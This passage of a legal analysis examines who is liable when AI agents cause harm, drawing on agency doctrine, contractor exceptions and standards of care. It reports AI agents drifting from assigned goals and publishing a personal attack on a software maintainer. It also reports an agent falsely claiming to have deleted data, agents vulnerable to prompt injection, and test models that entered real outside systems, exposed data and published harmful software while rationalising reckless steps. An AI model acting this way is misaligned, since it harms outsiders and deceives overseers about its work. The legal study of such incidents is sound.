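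The *Dynamex* court's complaint about unpredictable tests supports such a presumption. An insurer who covers the airline needs to estimate its liability before a passenger falls ill, which is hard if liability depends on how a judge will weigh ten factors in a two-year case. A presumption would also help with evidence. The passenger has a screenshot of the agent's answer, while the airline has the system prompt, the permissions and the log, and the developer has the test results. Putting the burden on the deployer would give it a reason to keep good records and to demand them from its supplier. This would matter most in small cases, where hiring an expert to explain why an AI agent turned off the heating may cost more than repairing the neighbour's floor.

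The main objection is that such a rule would also apply to suppliers who pose little danger. Suppose two programmers sell an AI agent that designs birthday cakes. Because designing cakes is part of a bakery's usual business, every bakery that used the agent would be liable for the programmers' mistakes, and would probably ask them for insurance, audits and a promise to repay any damages. A large AI company could easily meet those demands, so the programmers might lose customers to it even if their product were just as safe.

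Insurance for a harmless product should be cheap where insurers have years of claims to go on, because nobody pays damages unless somebody gets hurt. Insurers have much less experience with AI agents, so they may charge the programmers for uncertainty as well as risk.

The argument from certainty is also weaker than it looks. *Alcazar* shows that a lot can depend on how a business is described. The presumption would also settle only the relationship, so the passenger would still have to prove that the answer about nuts was careless and made her ill. (Presumptions about defective products are a separate matter.) The argument from evidence is stronger, but courts could address missing evidence more narrowly. For example, they could adopt Yao's proposal to draw conclusions against a company whose logs are missing, without presuming anything about companies that kept them.

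A legislature that wants a presumption would do better to base it on what the AI agent can do than on how close the work is to the hirer's business. It could presume that the deployer is liable when the agent can move money, control equipment or give safety advice, and let the deployer rebut this by showing from its records that another company controlled the step that caused the harm. This presumption would cover the service that controls a bakery's gas but not the one that designs its cakes. Condition B would instead make the bakery responsible for the cake designers but not for the gas company.

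## Deciding whether a harmful act was within the agent's job

To hold the management firm liable as an employer, the neighbour would have to show that shutting off the heating fell within the scope of employment, even if he persuaded a court to treat the firm's AI agent as an employee. Under section 7.07(2) of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, employees act within that scope when they perform assigned work or do something else that is subject to the employer's control. They act outside it when they follow an independent course of conduct that they do not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

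Lawyers distinguish a detour from a frolic, a term that comes from an English judge's 1834 reference to a servant "on a frolic of his own". Suppose a caretaker is driving a van to collect a boiler part for his firm, goes half a mile out of his way to buy lunch, and hits a cyclist. The firm will probably have to pay, because he was on its errand and the detour was minor. If he had taken the van to the seaside for the weekend, he would have been on a frolic, and the firm would not be vicariously liable.

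The burst pipes are an easy case under this rule because the AI agent was assigned to deal with a leak and shut off the heating to stop it. Forbidding the agent to shut down the whole building would probably not have protected the firm from liability, because an employee who does assigned work in a forbidden way is usually still doing the work. Even deliberate wrongs can fall within the job. Cheong and colleagues list a case in which an employer was liable for an employee who lied to customers to win sales, since talking to customers was part of the job.

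In most accidents involving AI agents, the agent will probably have chosen a bad way to pursue a goal that somebody set. The difficult cases are those where the goal does not explain what the agent did.

### An AI agent that changes its goal

Yao uses the term "autonomous drift" for cases where an AI agent, without checking with the user, replaces the goal it was given or takes steps unconnected with that goal. Yao compares drift to an employee's frolic. In Yao's view, the user's vicarious liability ends, and the developer becomes strictly liable for a defective design because it built a system that could abandon the user's plan without having to ask.

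Yao's main example comes from lawsuits against Character Technologies, which offers chatbots as companions. In it, a chatbot gradually starts encouraging a vulnerable user to self-harm over many conversations, though nobody had asked it to discuss the subject. Holding the developer liable seems right if those are the facts. But the example hardly tests the rule, because the user is the victim and nobody would hold him liable. It also doesn't separate the developer from the deployer, since one company built and ran the chatbot.

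The rule matters more when a business deploys an AI agent that departs from its assigned work and injures someone outside the business. Suppose the management firm's agent stopped arranging repairs and began sending false accusations about a tenant to his employer. Yao writes of releasing the user from liability, but the frolic rule releases employers, and the firm would certainly try to invoke it. If it succeeded, the tenant would have to prove a claim against the developer or show that the firm itself had been careless.

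Cheong and colleagues object that scope depends partly on human failings and motives, which is a good argument against the comparison with a frolic. A caretaker can go to the seaside because he has a life outside work, but an AI agent that writes false accusations is not doing so in its own time. But the objection does not show that employers should escape liability, because a court might conclude that if nothing can take software outside the scope of its job, everything it does is within that scope.

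### The drunken seaman and characteristic risks

In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a federal appeals court in New York considered an employee whose conduct served no purpose of his employer. A Coast Guard seaman returned drunk to his ship, which was in a drydock for repairs, and turned wheels on the drydock wall. The wheels controlled valves that let in water. The ship slid off its blocks and hit the wall, and part of the drydock sank.

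The government argued that the seaman had not been trying to serve it. Judge Henry Friendly thought the facts gave little support for finding otherwise, but held the government liable anyway. In his view, an enterprise could not fairly disclaim responsibility for accidents that were "characteristic of its activities", and sailors were well known for drinking ashore. The government could be liable without having foreseen that one of them would turn those particular wheels. But Friendly said it would not have been liable if the seaman had burned down the bar or caused an accident on the street while walking back, because there he posed no greater risk than anyone else.

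On this approach, the deployer would often be liable for drift. A business that uses software able to set its own intermediate goals exposes other people to the risk that it will set bad ones. The tenant whose employer receives false accusations is in much the same position as the owner of the drydock. *Bushey* would not prevent him from suing the developer too, but he would not need to win that claim to recover damages.

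*Bushey* also answers much of Cheong and colleagues' objection, because a court that asks what risks an enterprise brings with it does not need to find a motive. AI agents have characteristic failings too. Cheong and colleagues describe agents that missed instructions as the number of constraints grew, gave administrator access to a stranger with a fake display name, and started background processes that had no stopping point. A court could treat such failings as risks that the enterprise brings with it, much as Friendly treated sailors' drinking.

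*Bushey*'s limit is hard to apply to an AI agent because everything the agent does results from somebody having deployed it, whereas a seaman can go places where he is just another member of the public. The limit would mostly have to depend on the people involved. If a tenant tricked the repairs agent into writing abusive letters to a former partner, the tenant's personal motive would be a reason to excuse the firm. A criminal who stole the firm's password and ran the agent for his own purposes would resemble someone who had stolen its van.

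The case is harder when a stranger hides instructions in an email that the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. The stranger has his own motive, but AI agents are so well known to be vulnerable to prompt injection that a court following *Bushey* would probably treat the harm as a characteristic risk.

Not every court would follow *Bushey*, and section 7.07(2) still refers to what the employee intended. A court bound by that wording could look for purpose in the AI agent's recorded steps by asking whether they led from the assigned goal to the harm. Yao proposes a way to do this.

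### Four questions about a coding agent's attack

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, who maintains software that outsiders can contribute to, reported that an AI agent had published a personal attack on him after its proposed code was rejected. By Yao's account, the agent's operator had given it broad freedom to find bugs, propose fixes, respond to activity on the code-sharing site GitHub, and blog. The operator reportedly wrote minimal prompts and did not review the post before the agent published it.

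Yao proposes that courts classify the harmful step by using the interaction log to answer four questions. The table applies these questions to the published attack.

| Yao's question | Answer on the reported facts |
|---|---|
| Did a person give the AI agent an overall goal? | Yes. The operator wanted it to find and fix bugs and to blog. |
| Does a chain of declared subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as means to an end? | Unclear. The post may have been a way to get the code accepted, or the agent may have adopted a new aim of attacking the maintainer. |
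| Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and permissions? | In part. The agent had permission to blog, but the operator does not seem to have told it to attack anyone. |
| Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by doing something irreversible, legally significant or harmful to outsiders? | Yes. The post affected someone outside the arrangement and might have been defamatory, and nobody approved it. |

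Only the answer to the second question can make the act a frolic. A step may exceed the AI agent's permissions and still be a means to the assigned goal, as the sponsorship deal was in the Davos case. The answer to the fourth question helps decide whether the system should have asked for confirmation, which is a design issue.

Yao divides the incident into stages. The operator's delegation was ordinary, the agent moved towards drift when it wrote the attack, and publication without review raised a question about the system's design. The operator's liability would depend on how much autonomy they knowingly granted and whether there were warning signs. The developer or deployer might bear primary liability if the system allowed an agent to publish such material without permissions or review suited to the risk.

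The second question is harder to answer than Yao suggests. If the log contained the subgoal "persuade the maintainer to reconsider", the post would be a means of getting the code accepted, though an ugly one. If the subgoal were "expose the maintainer", the agent would seem to have adopted a new aim, even if the post were identical. A vague goal also makes it easier to connect an act to the agent's job, since almost anything an AI agent publishes on a blog can count as blogging.

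Under Yao's approach, whether the attack was within the agent's job may make little difference to the operator. If the attack was a means to the assigned goal, Yao compares the operator to someone who hired a contractor. If the agent drifted from that goal, the operator is like the employer of someone on a frolic. Neither is ordinarily vicariously liable. The question matters much more if a court counts a right to control that the operator never used, because the court might then treat the agent as an employee and hold the operator liable for anything the agent did within the scope of its job.

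A case involving a human employee suggests that the coding agent's attack was within the scope of its job. Cheong and colleagues list a case in which an employee slammed down trays during an argument with a complaining customer and injured the customer. The employer was liable because handling complaints was the employee's job. The coding agent's job included responding to people on GitHub, and the attack was a response to one of them.

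*Bushey* leads to the same result without interpreting the agent's subgoals. If an operator gives an AI agent a blog and lets it publish posts about its dealings with other people without review, a false and hurtful post about one of them is a characteristic risk. That risk seems a better basis for liability than the wording of a subgoal. Shambaugh would still have to prove a tort, most likely by showing that the post contained a false and damaging statement of fact and not just harsh opinions.

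### When the log is missing or unreliable

Yao expects the evidence in such a case to be scattered among configuration files, scheduled tasks, blog drafts, GitHub comments and records of which model was running. An injured person can copy the public posts but must usually get the prompts and drafts from an opposing party. Yao would therefore require whichever developer or deployer controls the logging to keep records that nobody can alter without detection.

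If a party's records are missing, a court following Yao could draw conclusions against that party, penalise it for destroying evidence, or make it disprove the claim. Yao would also treat a failure to build adequate logging as evidence of defective design.

These remedies work well against one defendant but can conflict when there are two. Suppose both the operator and the developer of the coding agent had deleted their records. A court could infer against the operator that the attack served the assigned goal, which would place it within the scope of the agent's job. It could infer against the developer that the agent had drifted, which on Yao's approach would make the developer strictly liable. But it could not consistently find both about the same act. *Bushey* reduces this problem because a court can often identify a characteristic risk from the agent's task and permissions alone.

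A complete log can also be misleading. Cheong and colleagues cite research finding that the reasoning a model writes out does not faithfully record how it reached its answer. They also describe an AI agent that assured a researcher it had deleted certain names when they were still in the session's context. A court should therefore give more weight to the messages the agent sent, the tools it used and the permissions it had than to the reasons it gave. This makes Yao's second question less useful to the extent that the answer depends on declared subgoals.

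### Actual and apparent authority

A person harmed by an AI agent's promise or advice may have a claim that does not depend on employment. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains that actual authority depends on what the principal has communicated to the legal agent. For an AI agent, the evidence might be a user's command, a permission setting, or a habit of letting it do a certain kind of task. Apparent authority depends on what the principal has led an outsider to reasonably believe.

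Suppose the management firm presents its AI agent to tenants as "your repairs team", while the system prompt forbids it to offer money. The agent promises a tenant with no heating that the firm will pay for a hotel. The agent has no actual authority to promise this, but the tenant cannot see the prompt and may reasonably believe that a repairs team can make such an offer. For the agent to have apparent authority, that belief must come from something the firm did, not just from the agent's own claim to have authority.

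Section 7.08 of the Restatement extends this idea to torts such as misrepresentation and defamation. A principal can be vicariously liable when a legal agent commits the tort while acting with apparent authority, even if the legal agent is not an employee. Because the law does not allow a program to be a legal agent, a court would have to apply section 7.08 to an AI agent by analogy. This analogy is easier to make than the one with employment, because it depends largely on how the company presented the software to its customers.

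Frankfurt Kurnit discusses the Canadian chatbot case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), under agency law, but the tribunal decided it as a case of negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal found that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and had caused the customer a loss because he reasonably relied on its answer about a discount. It awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. It did not need to treat the chatbot as an employee or consider the scope of its job.

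On that ground, an airline that had tested its AI agent thoroughly before the agent gave the wrong answer about nuts could argue in its defence that it had been careful and that *Moffatt* did not apply. Under apparent authority, the airline's care would be irrelevant. The passenger would need to show that the airline had presented the agent as speaking for it, and that the answer itself was a tort.

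An American jury relied on appearances in a much graver case. Courthouse News' *Uber liable for sexual assault by driver* reports that in February 2026 a federal jury in Phoenix awarded $8.5 million to Jaylynn Dean, whose driver assaulted her during a ride in 2023. The jury cleared Uber of negligence and defective app design but found that the driver was its apparent agent. One juror pointed out that Uber's social media told people they were taking an Uber with "your Uber driver". The trial was the first of 20 planned test cases from more than 3,000 federal lawsuits.

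The verdict is hard to reconcile with the usual limits on scope of employment, since an assault serves no purpose of the employer. A lawyer for the plaintiffs, quoted in *Uber's Fight Over Sexual Assault Claims* (Brown, 2026), said the question was whether Dean reasonably believed the driver was acting for Uber and "within the scope of his apparent agency". But a passenger may reasonably believe a driver works for Uber without believing that an assault is part of his work.

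Courts applying California law have insisted on this distinction. In *Jane Doe v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that Uber was not vicariously liable for an assault on a passenger by a man posing as an Uber driver, because the assault was outside the scope of the job he appeared to have. According to Advocate Magazine's *Liability in TNC (Uber/Lyft) sexual-assault cases*, a state judge in San Francisco went further and ruled that Uber could not be vicariously liable for any driver's intentional torts. Dean's case arose in Arizona, but Uber argues that the law there also protects it. *Uber Says $8.5M Bellwether Sex Assault Verdict Can't Stand* (Kang, 2026) reports that Uber asked the trial judge in March to set the verdict aside.

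The verdict is therefore weak authority for the idea that appearances can replace the scope requirement. Many claimants harmed by AI agents would not need that idea, because the harm comes from the service the company advertised. Answering passengers' questions is the airline agent's job, so a careless answer about nuts is clearly within it. Apparent authority would not help the neighbour, who had never heard of the management firm's AI agent and relied on nothing the firm said about it.

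### When a third party refuses access

A user's permission may give an AI agent authority to act for the user, but it does not necessarily bind anyone else. A tenant can let a plumber into her own flat but not into the neighbour's. A federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to computers in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a service that brought together people's social media contacts and sent messages through Facebook with its users' agreement. The court held Power liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, because it kept accessing Facebook after Facebook told it to stop.

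Amazon tried to use that precedent against the AI company Perplexity, whose web browser, Comet, includes an AI agent that can shop for users. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents out. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that on March 9, 2026, a trial judge in California barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had collected. She found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's.

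Perplexity appealed, and on August 4 the Ninth Circuit set the order aside. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, explained that the agent takes screenshots on the customer's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions in return. Perplexity's servers do not communicate directly with Amazon's. The statute applies to a person who "accesses" a computer, and the court held that on these facts that person was probably the customer, using the AI agent as a tool. *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that in September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the agent.

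The appeal did not establish that a customer's permission is enough. The court decided that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, so it did not decide whose authorisation was necessary, and it left *Power Ventures* in place. It also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and whether a developer that controlled its AI agent more closely might itself gain access. Amazon can still use its terms of service to restrict what customers do on its site. A deployer whose own servers log in to another company's system after that company has refused access would be in a much weaker position than Perplexity.

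The user's permission could even help a third party that sues the user. If a customer tells an AI agent to buy something from a site that bans such agents, the instruction does not make the agent's access lawful, but it shows that the agent was doing its job. Similarly, a courier who climbs a locked gate to deliver a parcel is doing his job while trespassing.

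## Duties of care that remain when work is contracted out

If the management firm persuades a court that the developer is an independent contractor and that the AI agent is part of the developer's service, the neighbour can no longer treat the firm as an employer, but he may still be able to sue it. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of accident law, lists about two dozen exceptions to the contractor rule. In *Alonzo v. Menholt* (2024), the Minnesota Supreme Court recalled its 1937 remark that the rule mattered mainly as "a preamble to the catalog of its exceptions".

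Some exceptions make the hirer liable for its own carelessness in choosing or directing the contractor. Others make it liable for the contractor's carelessness, because the work is dangerous or the duty is too important to hand over. The table lists the exceptions most likely to matter for AI agents, together with the employer's own duty to choose and supervise its workers carefully.

| Rule | When the hirer is liable | What a deployer has to decide |
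|---|---|---|
| Negligent selection (Torts, § 411) | It took too little care in choosing a competent contractor | Whether the developer and the model have a good record at this task |
| Negligent training or supervision (Third Restatement of Agency, § 7.05) | It trained or supervised its own legal agent carelessly | What to change after a warning |
| Retained control (Torts, § 414) | It kept control over part of the work and used it carelessly | Which permissions to grant, and who will watch and intervene |
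| Peculiar or inherent danger (Torts, §§ 416 and 427) | The contractor neglected precautions against a danger the hirer should have expected | Which precautions to insist on, and whether to keep a person in charge |
| Abnormally dangerous activity (Torts, § 427A) | The activity caused harm, even if everyone was careful | Whether to use an AI agent for it at all |
| Non-delegable duty | The contractor breached a duty that belongs to the hirer | Which tasks a person must check because the law already fixes the result |

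### Choosing and supervising

In *Alonzo*, Menholt Farms hired a smaller farm, Braaten Farms, to haul its sugar beet harvest, and Braaten Farms employed a driver named Alberto Lopez. Near the end of an all-night shift in October 2018, Lopez crossed the centre line and seriously injured Pedro Alonzo, who was driving another truck. Lopez had a suspended licence and several convictions for driving while impaired. Darcy Braaten had once seen the licence from a foot away, and Menholt Farms had never asked how Braaten chose drivers.

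The Minnesota Supreme Court adopted section 411, under which a hirer must take reasonable care to employ a competent and careful contractor for work that could cause physical harm if done badly. The hirer must take more care when the work is more dangerous or requires more skill. It may assume that a contractor with a good reputation is competent to do simple, low-risk work, but it may have to investigate thoroughly before hiring one for highly dangerous specialist work. The judges divided evenly on whether the hirer in the case, Menholt Farms, had been careless, so the lower courts' rulings in its favor stood. The trial judge had thought a contractor's choice of driver was too remote from the hirer, while one appeal judge thought a jury could disagree because large trucks are dangerous.

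A deployer also relies on someone else's choice, since the management firm picks a developer and the developer picks a model. But the firm can test the AI agent much more easily than Menholt Farms could have tested Lopez. Before connecting the agent to the boiler, the firm could send it a hundred invented repair requests, including leaks on freezing nights. A good record at writing code is little evidence of how the agent would handle heating. Gabison and Xian (2025) point out in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that these systems can respond differently to the same prompt, so one successful demonstration is weak evidence. The firm should also repeat its tests when the developer changes the model, much as a haulage customer might ask about a new driver.

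A firm that makes a careless choice is liable only for harm caused by the flaw that made the choice careless. If the firm ignored reports that its AI agent misunderstood Spanish, and the agent then shut off the heating after a clear request in English, the careless choice did not cause the burst pipes. Section 411 also covers only physical harm, which includes damage to property but not the money Sebastian Heyneman spent on Davos.

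The employer's own duty, which Open Casebook lists as a separate basis for a principal's liability, continues after selection. But section 7.05 is difficult to apply directly to software because it covers legal agents, and comment e says programs are not legal agents. An older provision avoids this problem. According to AZ Common Law Causes of Action's *Negligent Hiring, Retention or Supervision* (2011), an Arizona appeals court adopted a rule that covers a business's careless use of improper "persons or instrumentalities" in risky work. Comment e calls programs instrumentalities, so the neighbour could cite that wording against the firm. The rule also covers improper or ambiguous orders, which could include a vague system prompt.

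Warnings often decide a supervision claim, because the injured person usually has to show that the employer knew or should have known that a worker was incompetent. Suppose the AI agent had shut off the heating in two flats in December, a tenant had complained, and the firm had left the agent's permissions unchanged. The neighbour would then have a much stronger case in January, because the firm could hardly claim not to know about a mistake recorded in its own log.

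Asking the AI agent whether it had corrected the problem would not be enough, because models can mislead their supervisors or tell them what they want to hear, as Gabison and Xian describe. They also suggest that when an AI agent passes part of its task to another AI agent, a court should usually treat a bad choice of agent as the human principal's failure to supervise. A firm that permits such delegation therefore needs a way to see which other agents are working on its boiler.

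### Retained control and the unused stop button

Section 414 applies to a hirer that keeps control over any part of a contractor's work and fails to use that control with reasonable care. The best-known limit on it comes from the California Supreme Court's *Hooker v. Department of Transportation* (2002). Paul Hooker operated a crane for a contractor building an overpass for Caltrans, the state's transport department. With its stabilising legs extended, the crane took up 18 feet of the overpass's 25-foot width, so he retracted them to let other vehicles pass. One day he swung the boom without extending the legs again, and the crane tipped over and killed him.

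Caltrans's senior representative had seen crane operators retract their cranes' legs and knew that this could make a crane unstable. Its engineer had the power to shut the project down. The court still ruled for Caltrans, by six votes to one, because Caltrans had only failed to use its control. To recover from the hirer, a contractor's employee must show that the hirer's use of control "affirmatively contributed" to the injury. An omission can sometimes qualify, for example if the hirer promised to take a safety measure and then didn't.

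A deployer that never uses its stop button cannot rely on *Hooker* against every claim, because the court's reasons depend on the fact that Hooker was an employee of the contractor. Workers' compensation, a form of insurance that pays for injuries on the job, had already paid his widow, and it limited what she could claim from the contractor. The court thought it unfair to make a passive hirer pay more than the contractor that had created the hazard. The neighbour has no such insurance, and the developer's liability to him has no such limit. *Hooker* might therefore protect the management firm if its AI agent injured a technician employed by the developer, but the reasoning gives the firm little protection against a claim by the neighbour.

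The neighbour would have to show that the hirer had more than a general right to stop the work. According to an official comment on section 414, which the dissenting judge in *Hooker* quoted, the hirer must have kept so much control that the contractor is not "entirely free to do the work in his own way". A stop button can therefore count for a lot under the control test but very little under section 414. This difference makes sense because almost any customer can halt a job without directing how the contractor does it.

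Besides having a stop button, the management firm wrote the system prompt, set the permissions and could have required approval. A court could find that the firm retained control over the means and then ask whether it used that control carefully. The dissent in *Hooker* lists useful questions, including who could see the danger, who could remove it, and at what cost. If an alert reached the building manager at nine in the evening and the pipes froze at three in the morning, the firm would have trouble explaining why nobody acted. If the damage took one second, the failure to press the button would hardly matter, but the firm's decision to grant the permission that allowed the damage still would.

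A deployer would be unwise to give up its stop button to avoid this duty. Under section 413, a hirer is liable if it should have recognised that the work needed special precautions and failed to provide for them. Removing the only means of stopping a dangerous AI agent would be good evidence of such a failure. A firm that tells its tenants somebody is monitoring the heating overnight would also find it hard to justify leaving the control room unstaffed.

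Even where *Hooker* applies, it does not protect every hirer. In a later case about the renovation of buildings at Hunters Point in San Francisco, the California Court of Appeal reversed a ruling for the site owner and general contractor because a trial was needed to settle the facts about their control. In *Sandoval v. Qualcomm Incorporated*, the California Supreme Court recognised a separate exception for cases where a hirer withholds critical information about a hidden hazard. If the management firm knew that the pipes in one wall froze easily and did not tell the developer, a technician hurt by a burst pipe might be able to rely on that exception.

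### Dangerous work and duties that cannot be passed on

Some work is dangerous enough that a hirer may have to pay for harm even if it chose a good contractor and did not interfere. In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Kelli Brandenburg v. Robert Luethi* (2014), Luethi had hired a company to spray weedkiller on his land, and his neighbours blamed the spray for damage to 79 of their trees. The court held that the work was inherently dangerous because harm was naturally to be expected and precautions could reduce the risk to a reasonable level. The case also shows why bystanders need this rule, because the contractor had meant to insure itself against spraying damage but said it had mistakenly ended up with a policy that excluded it.

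Sections 416 and 427 make the hirer liable for the contractor's failure to take the necessary precautions, even if the hirer was not at fault. Section 416 applies even if the contract required those precautions. The Wisconsin Supreme Court instead required the neighbours to prove that Luethi, the hirer, had himself failed to use ordinary care. In 1969 it had held that driving a school bus between two towns was not inherently dangerous. Under a comment on section 427, the hirer is not liable for the contractor's carelessness in routine details that involve no special risk.

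These rules depend on the danger of the work, so using an AI agent does not make a harmless job inherently dangerous. Controlling a building's heating in January is a closer case. Under the Wisconsin test, frozen pipes are a natural result of turning off the heating, and a minimum temperature setting would prevent most of them. But according to *Inherently Dangerous and Ultrahazardous Activities*, Colorado's test also requires a danger different in kind from the ordinary risks people face. Frozen pipes probably do not meet that requirement.

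The neighbour might argue that software's unpredictability is itself a special danger. The firm could answer that any contractor may make a mistake. That answer is fairly persuasive for an isolated error, but less so for well-known weaknesses, such as following instructions hidden in an email, if the developer knew how to reduce the risk and did not.

Section 427A makes a hirer that knows of the danger in an abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting, liable to the same extent as the contractor. The newer version of the rule, section 58 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, applies to a hirer that knew or should have known that the activity was abnormally dangerous (quoted in New York Appellate Digest, 2026). The activity must be uncommon and create a highly significant risk of physical harm despite reasonable care.

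Using an AI agent would seldom count as abnormally dangerous. If limits and monitoring can make the agent reasonably safe, its use is at most inherently dangerous. Agents in wide use would also fall outside the rule, however dangerous they were, because the rule covers only uncommon activities. Shavell (2024) thinks this restriction is a mistake because it exempts dangerous activities as common as hunting, construction and piping natural gas. He argues that the drafters of the first *Restatement of Torts* seem to have invented it. His objection is especially relevant to software, which can become common long before anyone knows how to make it safe.

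A duty can also be non-delegable because of a statute or a promise, even if the work is not very dangerous. If a law requires a landlord to keep smoke alarms working, the landlord is still responsible when a careless electrician leaves them broken. In a 1937 case cited in *Alonzo*, a boiler company had to pay for damage its subcontractor did to a customer's building, because the company had undertaken the job. If housing rules required the management firm to keep every flat above a certain temperature, the firm would be liable to the tenants left cold, even if the developer had caused the failure. The neighbour's flooded floor might not be the kind of harm the rules were meant to prevent, so he would have a stronger claim if he had a written promise from the firm to maintain the heating.

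For such duties, the firm should keep a person in charge who knows the required result and can restore the heating. This would make a breach less likely, but it would not excuse one or transfer the duty to that person.

### The 2026 testing incidents

Several of these duties would matter if somebody sued over the incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered three organisations' real systems during tests of the models' hacking abilities. A September assessment by Anthropic added a fourth incident. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

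In the incident with the most serious reported impact, a model gained access to several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. One model stopped once it realised its target was real, while another recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

If the company whose data was exposed sued Anthropic, Anthropic could reply that Irregular was an independent contractor. The company could then argue that Anthropic was negligent in choosing Irregular, but this argument would be weak. One misconfiguration does not show that hiring Irregular was careless, and nothing in Anthropic's accounts suggests that Irregular had a poor record.

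Retained control is a better fit. Irregular controlled the test environment, but Anthropic wrote the prompts, chose the models and ran them without the safeguards in its released products. Anthropic acknowledged that both companies could have checked the connections and reviewed the logs more thoroughly, and that real-time monitoring would have helped. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a person watching would have had time to intervene. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense" and had generally reviewed only samples of test transcripts afterwards.

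The claimant had no employees on the project, so it would not need to satisfy *Hooker*. But Anthropic did more than Caltrans, which had only let a dangerous practice continue. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access and set no limits on where they could search. It contributed to what followed much as a hirer does when it tells a demolition crew, without checking, that a building is empty.

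Some evidence also supports a supervision claim. Anthropic had already published milder examples of models rationalising their actions and taking reckless steps to finish a task. In its September assessment, it found both problems in the incidents and withdrew the earlier suggestion that the incidents were closer to operational failures. Anthropic could answer that its pre-release tests had not revealed misconduct this severe. But those tests were partly meant to discover what the models could do, which was a reason for stronger containment.

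The danger was probably inherent in the work, because a model instructed to attack computers, with no safeguards against doing so, can be expected to harm outsiders if it reaches the internet. But the tests were probably not abnormally dangerous, because precautions could have greatly reduced the risk. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

The claimant's greatest difficulty might be the type of harm. Sections 411, 414, 416 and 427 apply to physical harm, which probably does not include exposed data or stolen passwords. Section 7.05 and the Arizona rule refer more broadly to harm, but many courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss. The claimant might therefore need to rely on a statute on computer intrusion or data protection, even if it could show what Anthropic and Irregular should have done.

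### A careful human, a comparable AI system or a careful deployer

Most of these rules require reasonable care, so a court needs a standard to compare the AI agent or the company behind it against. The testing incidents show how much the choice of standard matters. Anthropic thought that a human tester who went to the same lengths as Claude Mythos 5 to publish the harmful software would probably have realized that this was no longer an exercise. Compared with a human tester, then, the model acted carelessly.

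A comparison with other AI systems is less clear. In a simulation based on the incidents, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. But the newer models did not exist when Mythos 5 was tested, and nobody would accept a human tester who attacked strangers in even 30 percent of exercises. A court could avoid choosing a model for comparison by asking what a careful deployer would have done. It would then consider whether the companies had checked the isolation, stated the limits of the exercise and arranged for somebody or something to stop it.

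Ayres and Balkin argue that replacing a person with an AI agent should not reduce the duty of care. The agent's work should therefore meet the standard expected of a person doing the same job. They would require the highest care from a company whose AI agent does the work of a fiduciary, someone the law requires to put a client's interests first. This human standard becomes too lenient, however, as systems outperform people. For example, an AI agent may be able to predict from hundreds of temperature readings which pipes will freeze. If it fails to act on that prediction, its conduct should still be open to criticism, even though no caretaker could have made it.

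An AI agent that is safer than a caretaker overall may still make a mistake that no caretaker would make. That mistake would be careless by the human standard, even if the agent had prevented ten other floods. This seems fair to the neighbour, who does not benefit from floods prevented elsewhere, and the firm still saves whatever those floods would have cost it.

The European expert group proposed comparing machines with one another once they outperform people. This standard would rise with the technology, but a court would have to decide whether to compare a system with the best one available, a typical one, or one at a similar price. If it chose the best, the management firm might be judged careless whenever a better model appeared. If it chose a typical one, firms might escape liability for a weakness because the whole industry shared it. Courts have long resisted that excuse. In 1932,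 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although most of their competitors lacked them too.

The steps a careful deployer must take will also change. Ayres and Balkin argue that people who use language models must currently take reasonable steps to verify the output, but expect that users may one day reasonably rely on systems that seldom invent facts. The management firm might likewise stop checking every repair. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, notes that AI systems already outperform people in various domains, and where they do, a manager who often overrules the AI agent could make the building less safe. Eventually, a firm might even be careless to rely on a caretaker if a much safer system is cheap.

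Better performance reduces the need for routine approvals more than the need for limits on what an AI agent can do. A very reliable agent controlling a building's heating could still make a rare mistake that freezes the pipes and floods the building, and a minimum temperature setting to guard against this costs almost nothing. A careful deployer might therefore remove routine approvals but keep the limits.

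The most workable approach is to use different standards for the software and the firm. When the firm's liability depends on treating the AI agent's act as a worker's, a court should require at least the care of a competent human, and more where comparable systems reliably do better. When the claim is about the firm's own selection, supervision or use of control, the court should compare the firm with a careful deployer. The second claim is harder for the neighbour to prove, because he needs the firm's prompts, logs and test results to show how carefully it used the software. For the first, he can find out what a competent caretaker would have done on a freezing night.

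## Dividing liability among developer, deployer and user

The burst-pipes case has so far involved two companies, but most AI agents have more than two behind them. Suppose the developer rents the agent's language model from a larger AI company. Cheong and colleagues trace an AI agent's behaviour to the company that trains the model, the company that hosts it, the developer that builds software around the model, the suppliers of the agent's tools, and the user who gives it a task. The table adds the deployer and shows what each party could have done about the neighbour's pipes.

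| Part of the system | Who usually controls it | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model company | Trained the model to ask before it shuts down a shared service |
| Hosting | The model company or a cloud provider | Kept a tested version of the model running |
| Software around the model | The developer | Built in an approval step and a minimum temperature |
| System prompt | The deployer, often starting from the developer's template | Told the AI agent never to turn off more than one flat's heating |
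| Tools | Their makers, such as the heating manufacturer | Made the boiler refuse a complete shutdown in frost |
| Permissions | The deployer | Withheld control of the whole building |
| Task | The user | Described the leak accurately and passed on any warning |

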